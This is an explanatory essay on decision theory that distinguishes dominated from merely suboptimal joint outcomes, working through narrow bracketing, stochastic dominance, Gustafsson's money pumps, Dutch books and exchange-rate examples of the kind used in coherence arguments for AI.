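# Dominated versus merely suboptimal joint outcomes, and what coherence arguments require

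## What is the difference between a dominated result and a merely suboptimal one?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options, often without knowing how each will turn out. Its textbook problems mostly concern one choice at a time. Real agents make many choices, and choices that each look sensible can add up to a poor total. For example, if someone buys insurance in March, changes jobs in June, and sells some shares in October, their bank balance in December depends on all three.

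A joint outcome is dominated if the agent could have had another that was better on any reasonable preferences. It is merely suboptimal if another was better only by one particular standard, and an agent with different preferences would have been content with the one it got. The distinction matters because coherence arguments try to show that an agent who breaks certain rules of preference or belief is open to dominated outcomes. Writers on AI safety have used these arguments to predict how very capable AI systems will behave.

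### Two decisions, four totals

The standard example comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, who gave students two decisions on the same questionnaire. The economists Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, reran it in pounds with the amounts divided by a hundred. In the first decision, a participant chooses between

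- A, a sure gain of £2.40, and
- B, a 25% chance to gain £10 and a 75% chance to gain nothing.

In the second, the choice is between

- C, a sure loss of £7.50, and
- D, a 75% chance to lose £10 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

The experimenters told participants to read both decisions before answering. They also explained that the random draws were independent and that the gains and losses from both decisions would be combined into one payment. Many people choose A and D, and neither choice looks silly. B is worth £2.50 on average, so choosing A means giving up an average of ten pence to avoid the risk. D has the same average loss as C but offers a chance of losing nothing.

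But the participant receives the sum of the two results. Choosing A and D adds a sure £2.40 to the result of D, which is either nothing or a £10 loss. Choosing B and C subtracts a sure £7.50 from the result of B. With B and D, the chances of the two draws multiply. The participant wins £10 and loses nothing with probability 1/4 × 1/4, loses £10 and wins nothing with probability 3/4 × 3/4, and breaks even the rest of the time.

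| Choices | Joint result | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | −£5.10 for certain | −£5.10 |
| A and D | 25%: +£2.40; 75%: −£7.60 | −£5.10 |
| B and C | 25%: +£2.50; 75%: −£7.50 | −£5.00 |
| B and D | 1/16: +£10; 6/16: £0; 9/16: −£10 | −£5.00 |

The joint result is what all the choices yield together, and we judge it against what every other available combination would have yielded. A and D together have the same odds as B and C, but pay ten pence less in each case. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore prefer B and C, however they feel about risk.

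A and D is the only one of the four combinations that nobody could sensibly choose. Its low average isn't the reason, because A and C has the same average, and a very cautious person could sensibly take it to rule out the £7.50 loss. A gambler could sensibly take B and D for the small chance of coming out £10 ahead.

People end up there through narrow bracketing, which means judging each choice by itself even though its results will be added to those of other choices. Someone who plays safe with gains and gambles with losses will pick A when looking only at the first decision and D when looking only at the second. Rabin and Weizsäcker define a narrow bracketer as someone who applies a preference ranking separately to each set of options. A broad bracketer with the same tastes applies that ranking to all possible combinations, here the four rows of the table. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show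 that almost any attitude to risk will produce a similar result under narrow bracketing.

### Two kinds of dominance

Someone who chose A and D might object that it is sometimes the better choice. If the draw for D is lucky and the draw for B would have come up blank, A and D pays £2.40, while B and C would have lost £7.50.

It is sometimes the luckier one. Each draw has four equally likely outcomes, one good and three bad, so the two together have sixteen:

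| What the two draws bring | Chances out of 16 | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wins, D loses nothing | 1 | +£2.40 | +£2.50 |
| B wins, D loses £10 | 3 | −£7.60 | +£2.50 |
| B wins nothing, D loses nothing | 3 | +£2.40 | −£7.50 |
| B wins nothing, D loses £10 | 9 | −£7.60 | −£7.50 |

A and D comes out £9.90 ahead in 3 chances out of 16, £10.10 behind in another 3, and ten pence behind in the remaining 10.

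So B and C does not dominate A and D state by state. An option is statewise dominated when, however chance turns out, it is never better than a single alternative and is sometimes worse, and those three lucky chances break that condition. But B and C does stochastically dominate A and D. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives the usual definition. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every payoff, it offers at least as good a chance of doing at least that well, and for some payoff it offers a better chance. Both combinations are certain to pay at least −£7.60. B and C is certain to pay at least −£7.50, while A and D has only a 25% chance of that. Each has a 25% chance of paying at least £2.40. B and C has a 25% chance of paying £2.50, and A and D has none.

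The dominance here is especially strong, because B and C is the same gamble as A and D plus a sure ten pence. Rabin and Weizsäcker measure the strength of dominance by an amount δ. If F(x) is the chance that a gamble pays x or less, one gamble dominates another by δ when F(x + δ) for the better gamble is never higher than F(x) for the worse one. Anyone who prefers more money then likes the better gamble at least as much as the worse gamble plus δ in cash. Dominance is often weaker than this. Tarsney describes two tickets on one coin toss, one paying $1 on heads and the other $2 on tails. The tails ticket stochastically dominates the heads ticket, but it isn't the heads ticket plus a guaranteed sum, since each ticket has a half chance of paying nothing. The difference matters because a few theories of choice allow people to take stochastically dominated gambles, but even those don't allow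 A and D over B and C.

The best argument for counting stochastic dominance against an option that might still turn out better starts by supposing that a single draw settles both gambles, so that B wins in exactly the cases where D loses nothing. Then B and C would pay ten pence more than A and D in every case, and so would dominate it state by state. Using a single draw doesn't change the odds of any total that either pair could pay. If only those odds matter, A and D is just as bad a choice when separate draws settle the gambles. Tarsney also argues, less formally, that whatever merit someone finds in the dominated option, the other option is at least as likely to be at least that good.

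The argument depends on the claim that only the odds matter. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, calls this claim Stochasticism and notes that some philosophers reject it where outcomes are infinite or can't be compared. Russell accepts it but shows that the usual threshold test goes wrong in such settings too. Suppose a writer choosing a café wants good espresso and a calm room, but considers neither better than the other, nor the two equally good. One café provides both two thirds of the time and is shut the other third, which ruins the day. The other provides both a third of the time, only the espresso a third, and only the calm room a third. For each of the four possible outcomes, the unreliable café is at least as likely as the other to provide something as good. It therefore passes the test, although a sensible writer might well avoid it. The test can be fixed by also checking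 sets of outcomes, such as "at least one of the two", which the unreliable café provides two thirds of the time and the other always provides.

None of this applies to money, where any two totals can be compared and the simple test works. For money, the principle is about as widely accepted as any in decision theory. The leading rivals to the standard theory also satisfy it, and economists replaced the original version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose, largely because it allowed violations.

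### A loss that dominates nobody

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague turned down one bet but would gladly have taken a hundred. Benartzi and Thaler (1993) retell the story in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* and reduce the number of bets from a hundred to two.

Suppose an agent gets the offer twice, with separate coin tosses, and refuses both times. It ends with $0. Accepting both times would have given it a 25% chance of losing $200, a 50% chance of gaining $100 and a 25% chance of gaining $400, for an average gain of $100. That is far more than the ten pence in the first example, yet neither combination dominates the other. Refusing twice guarantees the agent at least $0, while accepting twice has only a 75% chance of that. But accepting twice has a 75% chance of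 paying at least $100, and refusing twice has none.

So whether the refusals were a mistake depends on the agent's tastes, which are usually represented with expected utility. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, for how much the agent values it. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the chance of that outcome, and the agent prefers the option with the highest sum. An agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. One such axiom is transitivity, under which an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

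The axioms put very few limits on the utilities. Benartzi and Thaler try a rule on which a dollar lost counts 2.5 times as much as a dollar gained. A bet with equal chances of winning $200 or losing $100 scores 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so the agent refuses it. Two such bets score 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 500 = +25, so the agent would accept the pair. More generally, if a lost dollar counts w times as much as a gained one, a single bet scores 100 − 50w and the pair scores 150 − 50w. The agent would accept a single bet when w is below 2 and the pair when w is below 3.

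| Weight on losses | One bet | Both bets | Judging each bet alone | Best by its own ranking of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +25 | +75 | accepts both | accept both |
| 2.5 | −25 | +25 | refuses both | accept both |
| 4 | −100 | −50 | refuses both | refuse both |

The agents with weights of 2.5 and 4 behave identically and both end with $0, but only the agent with a weight of 2.5 has made a mistake by its own standards.

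### Three verdicts

It is worth keeping three verdicts apart, because people who study a string of choices can easily slide from one to another.

A joint result is dominated if it is worse under every preference that favours more money, which amounts to some available combination stochastically dominating it. The combination of A and D is dominated in this sense, and an observer can establish this knowing only that the agent wants more money. Tarsney points out that an agent who obeys the expected utility axioms and values more over less can prefer one option to a second exactly when the second doesn't stochastically dominate the first.

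A joint result is merely suboptimal when the agent would rank another available joint result higher but no available result dominates it, as with the agent whose weight is 2.5. An observer needs to know much more to identify a result like this than to identify a dominated one. They need to know roughly how heavily the agent weighs losses, and that it would weigh them the same way in a total as in a single bet. If the agent has only ever judged bets one at a time, its choices don't show whether it would. Rabin and Weizsäcker think people typically lose some utility this way even when they avoid dominated results. They focus on dominated results because those are errors whatever people's preferences are, and they concede that counting them doesn't measure how much utility people lose.

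A joint result may also be worse only by an outsider's measure. An economist who scores agents by average winnings will find that the agent with a weight of 4 gave up $100. That agent could study every combination and still refuse both bets.

A dominated result is also worse by the agent's own ranking, as long as that ranking favours more. A result can be worse by that ranking without being dominated, and both of the weaker verdicts fall under "merely suboptimal". "Merely" describes the kind of loss, not its size. In Tarsney's example, someone can choose between a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 51% chance of saving 10, and cares only about saving as many as possible. Choosing the 10 gives up nearly 495 lives on average. The expected-utility axioms still permit that choice, given enough aversion to risk, and the other option doesn't dominate it, because the smaller rescue is slightly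 more likely to save somebody. Tarsney takes this to show that the axioms are incomplete as a guide to choice, which seems right.

Whether a result is dominated depends on what goes into the total, so any claim of dominance has to specify the total. Tarsney proves that if an agent is uncertain enough about the rest of what it cares about, and extreme values there are not too improbable, an option with a higher average can stochastically dominate its rival once that background is included. So even if refusing two bets is merely suboptimal when only their payoffs are counted, it might be stochastically dominated when the rest of the person's lifetime wealth is included.

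Coherence arguments rely on the strongest of the three verdicts. The two best-known kinds are the money pump, a known series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, and the Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Both are supposed to persuade an agent whose preferences are in dispute, so the loss can't depend on a utility function the agent may not have. If the agent with a weight of 4 is told that it passed up $100 on average, it can answer that it cares more about not losing $200, but the person who chose A and D has no such answer.

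## What kind of loss does a money-pump argument need?

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the fullest statement of the money-pump argument. For three of the four axioms of expected utility theory, he argues that an otherwise rational agent who broke the axiom would, in some possible situation, fall into a money pump, paying for what it could have kept. For the fourth he settles for something weaker. A money pump is a narrower kind of loss than a dominated result, because the agent must end up worse off than if it had refused every offer, not just worse off than under some other combination of choices.

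### A pump that foresight stops

Gustafsson begins with a story that goes back to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. A dean has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, which is less prestigious but pays a lot more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one, because in each case the preferred job is more prestigious and pays only a little less. Their preferences are therefore cyclic, which violates transitivity.

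Suppose the candidate holds the full professorship and the dean offers three trades in turn: the full professorship for the assistant one, the assistant one for the associate one, and the associate one plus $20 for the full one. A candidate who treats each trade as the only one they will ever make accepts all three and ends up with the original contract and $20 less. Gustafsson calls this way of choosing myopic, and it amounts to narrow bracketing applied to a series of trades.

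The dean can then start again. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Money pumping* calls a pump strong when it returns everyone to exactly where they began, so the trader can repeat it until the victim runs out of money. In a weak pump, the victim ends up where they would have been without trading, but a lottery is resolved along the way, so the trader can collect only once.

The candidate might try to avoid being money-pumped by refusing to give up anything for a trade. Gustafsson replies that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so there must be some loss small enough that they would accept it to make the trade. The loss doesn't have to be money, since someone who didn't care about money could keep giving it away without being irrational. Gustafsson calls a version of an option a "souring" if it is exactly like the original except that it is certainly worse in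 some respect the agent cares about.

A better escape is to look ahead. The candidate has to know the whole schedule of offers, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't a sign of irrationality. And a candidate who knows the schedule can reason backwards from the end:

- Holding the associate professorship, they would pay the $20 to get the full one back.
- Holding the assistant professorship, they therefore see that trading it away leads to the full professorship less $20. They like the assistant professorship better than that, so they would keep it.
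- Holding the full professorship at the start, they see that the first trade leads to the assistant one for good. They prefer that, so they accept.

They make one trade, refuse the next and leave with a contract they prefer to their original one. Their preferences are still circular, but the dean gets nothing.

### A pump that works despite foresight

The dean can fix this by asking for the money first. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate again starts with the full professorship. The dean first offers to let them pay $20 to keep it. If they refuse, the dean offers to exchange it for the associate professorship. If they refuse that too, the dean offers to exchange it for the assistant professorship. The offers stop once the candidate accepts one, and a candidate who refuses all three keeps the full professorship for free.

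Again the candidate reasons backwards, so the table starts with the last offer.

| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing leads to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professorship for the full one | Assistant | Full | Accept |
| Associate professorship for the full one | Associate | Assistant | Accept |
| Pay $20 and keep the full one | Full, less $20 | Associate | Accept |

So the candidate pays at once. They know that if they don't, they will later take the associate professorship, and they would rather be a full professor with $20 less. But they could have been a full professor and kept the $20 by saying no three times.

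An earlier design by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz also catches agents who look ahead, by repeating offers that the agent refuses. But it requires the agent to keep trusting its own future choices even at points it could only have reached by choosing irrationally, and an agent might well lose that trust after such a mistake. The upfront version avoids this problem because accepting the offer that foresight recommends ends the game. Gustafsson only has to assume that the agent stays rational, and expects to stay rational, at points it can reach without making a mistake.

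If the candidate's preferences would stay the same when the terms changed by a penny, a longer money pump can take more than $1,000,000 from them. But Gustafsson thinks the amount doesn't matter to the argument, because paying even a penny for something you could have kept for free shows the same thing.

### The Principle of Unexploitability

Behind all this is an assumption that Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability. Suppose an agent could follow either of two plans, one leading to X and the other to X−. The principle says that the agent doesn't follow the plan leading to X− if four conditions hold:

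- X− is a souring of X.
- The agent prefers X to X−.
- Both plans are available, and the plan leading to X is the only available one that amounts to walking away from every offer.
- The agent knows what series of choices it faces.

Requiring a souring keeps the agent's attitude to risk out of the argument. Someone who refuses both of Samuelson's bets ends with $0 for certain, which isn't a soured version of a gamble that might lose $200. Even if the refusal is a mistake by the person's own standards, no money-pump argument can use it. When the results are gambles, Gustafsson wants the souring to hold state by state, so that the agent does worse however chance turns out. He therefore denies that two well-known cases by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, and one from an earlier paper of his own, are money pumps.

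Because the argument requires a plan of walking away, we compare the agent's outcome with what it would have had if it had refused every offer, not with the best outcome it could have reached. A plan counts as available if the agent could intentionally follow it from its current position. Some philosophers object that the candidate can't secure the free full professorship, since they can't make their later self refuse the later offers. Gustafsson replies that paying the $20 is sensible given the candidate's preferences, and that he is attacking those preferences.

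Finally, the dean need not exist. Gustafsson assumes that if a set of preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, then having those preferences is irrational in every situation. Otherwise your rationality would depend on whether you happened to meet such a dean. So you can't defend such preferences by saying that money pumps are rare.

The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to treating such losses as a sign of irrationality at all. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people who each choose rationally end up with a result worse for both than one they could have reached together. Hedden argues that if this doesn't make either of them irrational, a similar loss produced by a person's earlier and later selves shouldn't show that the person is irrational. Gustafsson answers that a prisoner's dilemma arises only because the two players want different things. The candidate's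 earlier and later selves have the same preferences, and each knows what the earlier ones did, so they ought to be able to coordinate.

### Benefits the agent never took

Now suppose the dean lays three pairs of contracts on the desk. The candidate picks a pair and then picks one contract from it.

| Pair | With a $20 fee | Free | Candidate takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Full | Associate | Full, less $20 |
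| Two | Associate | Assistant | Associate, less $20 |
| Three | Assistant | Full | Assistant, less $20 |

Whichever pair they pick, they pay $20 for a contract that was free in another pair. This is Gustafsson's Three-Way Money Pump, which he takes from the philosopher John Cantwell, though he doesn't accept it as a money pump. The dean can't predict which pair the candidate will pick, and so may have to hand over a different contract to collect the $20. The candidate may even be pleased, because if they came in with the full professorship and left with the assistant professorship less $20, they prefer what they now have. In that case they have missed a sure benefit, but they haven't paid for anything they already held.

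Gustafsson thinks the dean's profits matter, because it isn't enough that the candidate paid $20 for a contract they could have had for nothing. He admits that money pumps would be much easier to build if it were enough, but he thinks this standard would also condemn preferences that have nothing wrong with them.

His example is the Infinite Money Pump. A trader offers $1 to an agent that likes having more money, then offers to raise that to $2, then to $3, and so on without end. The agent can stop at any time and keep what it has, but if it never stops, it has to return everything and pay an extra dollar. Wherever it stops, it could have had more by stopping one step later, and never stopping is the worst plan. So every plan forgoes a sure benefit, although there is nothing wrong with wanting more money.

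The agent doesn't have to pay, though, since it can stop at any point. Gustafsson shows that foresight couldn't force it to accept every offer. If rationality required accepting every offer, the agent would see at the start that accepting leads to losing a dollar and refusing leads to losing nothing, so it would refuse the first offer, which contradicts the assumption. A blameless agent therefore sometimes can't avoid missing out on a benefit, but it can always avoid paying for what it could have kept.

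The example shows that "never settle for less than you could surely have had" can't be a rule without exceptions. But it depends on there being infinitely many options. Among finitely many options, at least one is always undominated, so an agent that looks at all of them can avoid a dominated result. A weaker rule is that an agent shouldn't take a dominated result when an undominated one is available. This rule applies to the three pairs on the dean's desk, and the infinite case isn't a counterexample to it, because every plan there is dominated.

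Gustafsson himself relies on something close to this. To argue that a rational agent must be able to rank any two options, he uses a principle called the Irrationality of Single Sourings. It applies to an agent that can either take X now or move on to a choice between Y and a soured X. If the agent knows this, moves on, and then takes the soured X, its sequence of choices is irrational, even if refusing everything would not have left it with X. So he already counts a forgone benefit as an error in at least some short, finite problems. He doesn't think it amounts to exploitation, though, because he treats giving a trader something for nothing as a separate concern.

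### A loss that comes arbitrarily close

Gustafsson doesn't have a strict money pump for the fourth axiom, Continuity. Continuity requires that if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. Someone violates Continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but wouldn't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar.

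A trader can exploit them by first giving them a gamble that almost certainly yields two candy bars but carries a minute chance of death. The trader then offers to replace it with two candy bars for certain, for a fixed fee. They will pay, and they would pay the same fee even if the chance of death were a million times smaller. The trader therefore collects the same sum however unlikely the swap is to make a difference. Gustafsson also describes the reverse case, an agent who will pay a fixed sum for the slightest chance of a prize.

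This loss isn't dominated, because the person who paid survives in the one case in a trillion where the gamble would have been fatal. An ordinary person who thinks the fee is too high disagrees with them about how to weigh a tiny risk, and a dominance argument is supposed to avoid such disagreements. So Gustafsson needs a further assumption, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability, under which an agent mustn't give up a fixed amount for a result that is arbitrarily likely to be what it would have had anyway, minus the payment. On whether this is as plausible as the original principle, he writes "Maybe not," though he still finds it compelling.

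There is good reason to think nothing stronger is available. Gustafsson mentions stochastic leximin, a way of ranking gambles that compares their worst outcomes first and uses better outcomes only to break ties. If the preferences over outcomes are sensible, this ranking satisfies the other three axioms and violates Continuity, yet no money pump can inflict a sure loss on an agent who follows it.

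The candy-bar person might say that death is infinitely worse than missing a candy bar. Gustafsson answers a similar objection by arguing that someone with infinitely strong preferences should be willing to pay any finite sum for any change in the odds, which looks fanatical. But he concedes in a note that an infinite difference may be exactly what justifies the fanaticism. The case for Continuity then depends on a judgement about how much people may reasonably care about small chances.

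### Does there have to be an exploiter?

The loss in a money pump does not depend on anyone meaning harm. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty suggests replacing the exploiter with a kindly old ice-cream seller who charges a token fee and only wants people to get the flavours they like. Customers with circular preferences still end up with less money and are better off in no respect.

Dougherty's own pump doesn't depend on backward induction. Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, however much ice cream she already has. The seller offers to swap her vanilla for strawberry, for a small fee, her strawberry for chocolate, and her chocolate for vanilla. She can accept or refuse each offer separately. The table shows what she ends up with, depending on whether she accepts the vanilla-for-strawberry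 swap and what she does about the others.

| Other swaps she accepts | Accepts vanilla-for-strawberry | Refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Strawberry-for-chocolate only | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less the fee | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| Chocolate-for-vanilla only | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less the fee | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
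| Neither | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the fee | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

In every row, accepting gives her a pint of strawberry, while refusing would give her a pint of vanilla and the fee. She prefers the strawberry, so she accepts regardless of what she expects to do later. The same reasoning leads her to accept the other two swaps. She ends up in the top left of the table, where she has what she started with minus the fee, even though accepting each swap was better whatever she did about the others.

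Dougherty states two limits on the argument. First, it applies only to someone whose preferences between flavours stay the same however much they own. It therefore doesn't apply to a person whose preferences are circular for a single pint but sensible for two, or to circular preferences over something indivisible, like the candidate's job. Second, Jones's choices must not influence each other. If accepting one swap would cause her to accept the other two, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should compare the top left of the table with the bottom right, and refuse.

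Gustafsson's test doesn't seem to require a hostile exploiter. The Principle of Unexploitability mentions one only to pick out the plan of refusing everything, and Jones has that plan too. It is harder to decide whether to keep that plan as the standard of comparison. There is a good case for keeping it if the aim is to show that certain preferences are irrational, since the result then holds with no special exception for infinite cases. It is less suitable for judging how well an agent has done over a series of decisions, because agents seldom start out holding the combination they ought to have chosen. The candidate who pays $20 for a contract from one pair, when it was free in another, loses $20 either way.

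### A Dutch book

Dutch books apply the same idea to beliefs. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who is 51% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 51% confident that it won't. If they are willing to bet in line with these beliefs, they will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't.

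| | Rain ticket pays | No-rain ticket pays | Total price | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | $1 | $0 | $1.02 | −$0.02 |
| It doesn't rain | $0 | $1 | $1.02 | −$0.02 |

Each ticket looks fairly priced to the bettor, but together the two tickets lose two cents whatever the weather. Refusing both would have lost nothing, so the bettor ends up worse off in every state than if they had refused. The bookie can guarantee this loss without knowing anything about the weather.

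The longer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry under the same title gives the general result. If someone's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. If the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The loss is certain if someone places and settles the bets, but a person with inconsistent beliefs may never meet a bookie or may decline to bet.

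They might even profit by selling the same two tickets at 51 cents each, taking in $1.02 and paying out exactly $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this sure gain a "Czech book" and asks why the possible loss should count against inconsistent beliefs if the possible gain doesn't count in their favour. His solution is to assume that people also accept bets that are better than fair. Someone with consistent beliefs can then make a sure gain too, for instance by buying both tickets at 49 cents each, but only someone with inconsistent beliefs is also open to a sure loss.

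### Is A with D a money pump?

In the experiment from the previous section, participants who chose A and D got the same odds as B and C, but with ten pence less. This isn't a money pump as the experimenters presented it. Participants started with neither gamble and had to choose one option in each decision, so they couldn't refuse every offer. Their loss was a forgone benefit of ten pence. Because separate draws settled the two gambles, the benefit was sure only in the sense that it improved every outcome without changing the odds. Participants also can't appeal to the Infinite Money Pump, since they had only four combinations to consider.

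A small change brings the experiment much closer to a money pump. The participant starts with B and C, is told that two offers are coming, and is then offered A in exchange for B and D in exchange for C. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C, and who judges each swap by itself, accepts both. They could have refused both and kept B and C, and they prefer more money to less. Whether this is a money pump depends on whether A with D counts as a souring of B with C.

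Gustafsson defines a prospect as a probability distribution over outcomes, and as a distribution, A with D is B with C less ten pence. But when gambles are involved, he also wants the agent to lose in every state. Here the agent doesn't, because A and D sometimes turns out to be the luckier pair, so the swaps are a money pump only in distribution. A trader who makes the two swaps gains ten pence on average but loses £9.90 in 3 chances out of 16. For the average profit to be even twice its standard deviation, the trader would need about 15,000 customers with independent draws. The bookie selling rain tickets is certain to make two cents from the first customer.

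That doesn't help anyone who actually prefers A with D to B with C. One of Gustafsson's premises covers gambles whose outcomes can be paired one to one, with equal probabilities in each pair. If each outcome of one gamble is a souring of its partner in the other, a rational agent prefers the unsoured gamble. The outcomes of A with D are sourings of those of B with C, so the principle implies that a rational agent prefers B with C, and the argument needs no trader. But participants who chose A and D may not have preferred A with D to B with C, since they may never have compared the two totals.

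The trader can also remove the risk by settling both gambles with a single draw, as in the earlier argument for stochastic dominance. Someone who considers each swap separately has no reason to choose differently, but now they lose ten pence in every state and have paid for something they could have kept. This satisfies every clause of the Principle of Unexploitability. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that, by a version of the Dutch book theorem, any narrow bracketer who isn't risk neutral will end up with a dominated result in some series of choices between correlated gambles. They leave open whether people out to make money would want to set such traps, or be able to.

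A participant who adds up the two swaps before accepting either will refuse both, whether there is one draw or two. The dean's original three trades likewise worked only on a candidate who considered each one alone.

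## Can a coherent agent produce a merely suboptimal result?

Yes. An agent that compares every available combination and takes the one it ranks highest will never end up with a dominated result, and nobody can money-pump it. But someone who wants the same things in different proportions may still think it chose badly. Almost every undominated result is best by some consistent set of priorities, and no coherence argument can settle which of the two has better priorities.

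### Undominated results and exchange rates

Suppose an agent wants only apples and oranges, and can have one of three baskets: 10 apples, 10 oranges, or 6 of each. It takes 6 of each. Switching to the 10 apples would mean giving up six oranges to gain four apples, or 1.5 oranges per apple. Switching to the 10 oranges would mean giving up six apples to gain four oranges, or two thirds of an orange per apple. An agent will refuse both switches if it values an apple at anything between two thirds of an orange and 1.5 oranges, such as one orange.

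The same reasoning works for any basket that stays undominated when the agent can also mix the options, for instance by tossing a coin between them. Compared with the chosen basket, some alternatives have more apples and fewer oranges, and the agent would lose r oranges for each extra apple. Others have fewer apples and more oranges, and the agent would gain s oranges for each apple given up. If some s were higher than some r, the agent could mix those two alternatives so that, on average, it had as many apples as before and more oranges. The chosen basket would then be dominated.

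If no mixture does this, no s is higher than any r, so some exchange rate k lies between the s values and the r values. Let each basket's score be k × apples + oranges. Moving to an alternative with g more apples changes the score by g(k − r), and moving to one with m fewer apples changes it by m(s − k). Neither change is positive, so the chosen basket has the highest score.

With more goods, the argument is geometric. The results the agent can reach by mixing options form a region with no dents, and so do the results that would improve on the chosen one in some good without losing any of another. If the two regions don't overlap, a flat surface fits between them, and its slope gives a weight for each good. So if no option or mixture of options gives more of one wanted good and no less of the others, the choice maximises some weighted sum of the goods. This is the supporting-weights result.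 When there are finitely many options, all the weights can be positive. Conversely, a choice that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is undominated, since a dominating option would score higher.

So an agent that takes the 10 apples does not violate coherence. Its choice is the best one for anyone who values an apple at 1.5 oranges or more. Someone who values the two fruits equally would score it at 10 and the mixed basket at 12, and would consider the choice a mistake. It could also be a mistake by the agent's own standards, if the agent values the fruits equally but always acts as if an apple were worth two oranges. Even then, no available basket dominates the one it took.

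### A basket that no weights pick

The claim would be false without the words "or mixture of options". If the basket of 6 and 6 held 4 and 4 instead, none of the three baskets would dominate another. But with a weight of w on apples and 1 − w on oranges, the baskets would score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the weights must be at least a half, so one of the first two baskets always scores at least 5, and no weights make the basket of 4 and 4 the best choice.

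A coin toss between the other two baskets, 10 apples or 10 oranges, gives an average of 5 of each fruit, which is more than the 4 of each in the mixed basket. But the toss never delivers 5 of each. Someone making fruit salad, who cares only about whichever fruit they have less of, values the mixed basket at 4 and either outcome of the toss at 0. They can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory while choosing the mixed basket, because their utility isn't a weighted sum of the two fruits. The supporting-weights result applies to them only if average amounts are all that matter.

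But if the same three baskets are offered a hundred times and only the totals matter, always taking the mixed basket gives a dominated result without any coin tosses. It yields 400 apples and 400 oranges, while alternating between the first two baskets yields 500 of each.

### Prices for fruit and for lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, used exchange rates like these to introduce utility to beginners in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades.

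| Trade | Apples after | Oranges after | Makes sense if an orange is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | at least 4 apples |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | at most 2 apples |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | at most 3 apples |

She ends up with three fewer apples than if she had stayed at home. If she knew which offers were coming, this is a money pump. Her result is dominated as long as she prefers more apples to fewer and doesn't care about trading for its own sake, whatever an orange is worth to her. She didn't need a constant price in mind to avoid this, because following any fixed ranking of baskets that puts 8 apples and 1 orange above 5 apples and 1 orange would have made her refuse at least one of the trades.

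The Arbital essay also claims, more broadly, that if no set of relative values could explain Alice's trades, she could have rearranged them to get more fruit. This is true when she can split or repeat the trades, but not always when she must take or refuse each one whole. Suppose she has four apples and four oranges and can accept at most one of two offers, six apples for all her oranges or six oranges for all her apples. Refusing the first implies that she values an orange at more than 1.5 apples, and refusing the second implies that she values it at less than two thirds of an apple. No constant price is consistent with both refusals, yet either trade would have left her with less of one fruit.

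Yudkowsky's other example has higher stakes. The psychologists behind a study published in 2000 had asked people about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver for a five-year-old called Johnny or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants were angry at Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky gives him a budget of $100 million and a list of options that includes these:

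| Use of the money | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| A liver for Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

If Robert buys the liver and turns down the machine, he could buy the machine instead, save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. More generally, if he can't save any more lives by moving money around, his decisions must look as if he had put a consistent price on a life. He needn't have a price in mind. If he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 a life and rejects everything above $600,000, and nothing on the list falls in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his decisions equally well.

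Projects that can't be partly funded cause exceptions here too. A project that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs only $2,000 a life, but Robert can't afford it. And if he has $4 million left, he may have to spend it on saving eight people because a better project, which would save fifteen, costs $5 million.

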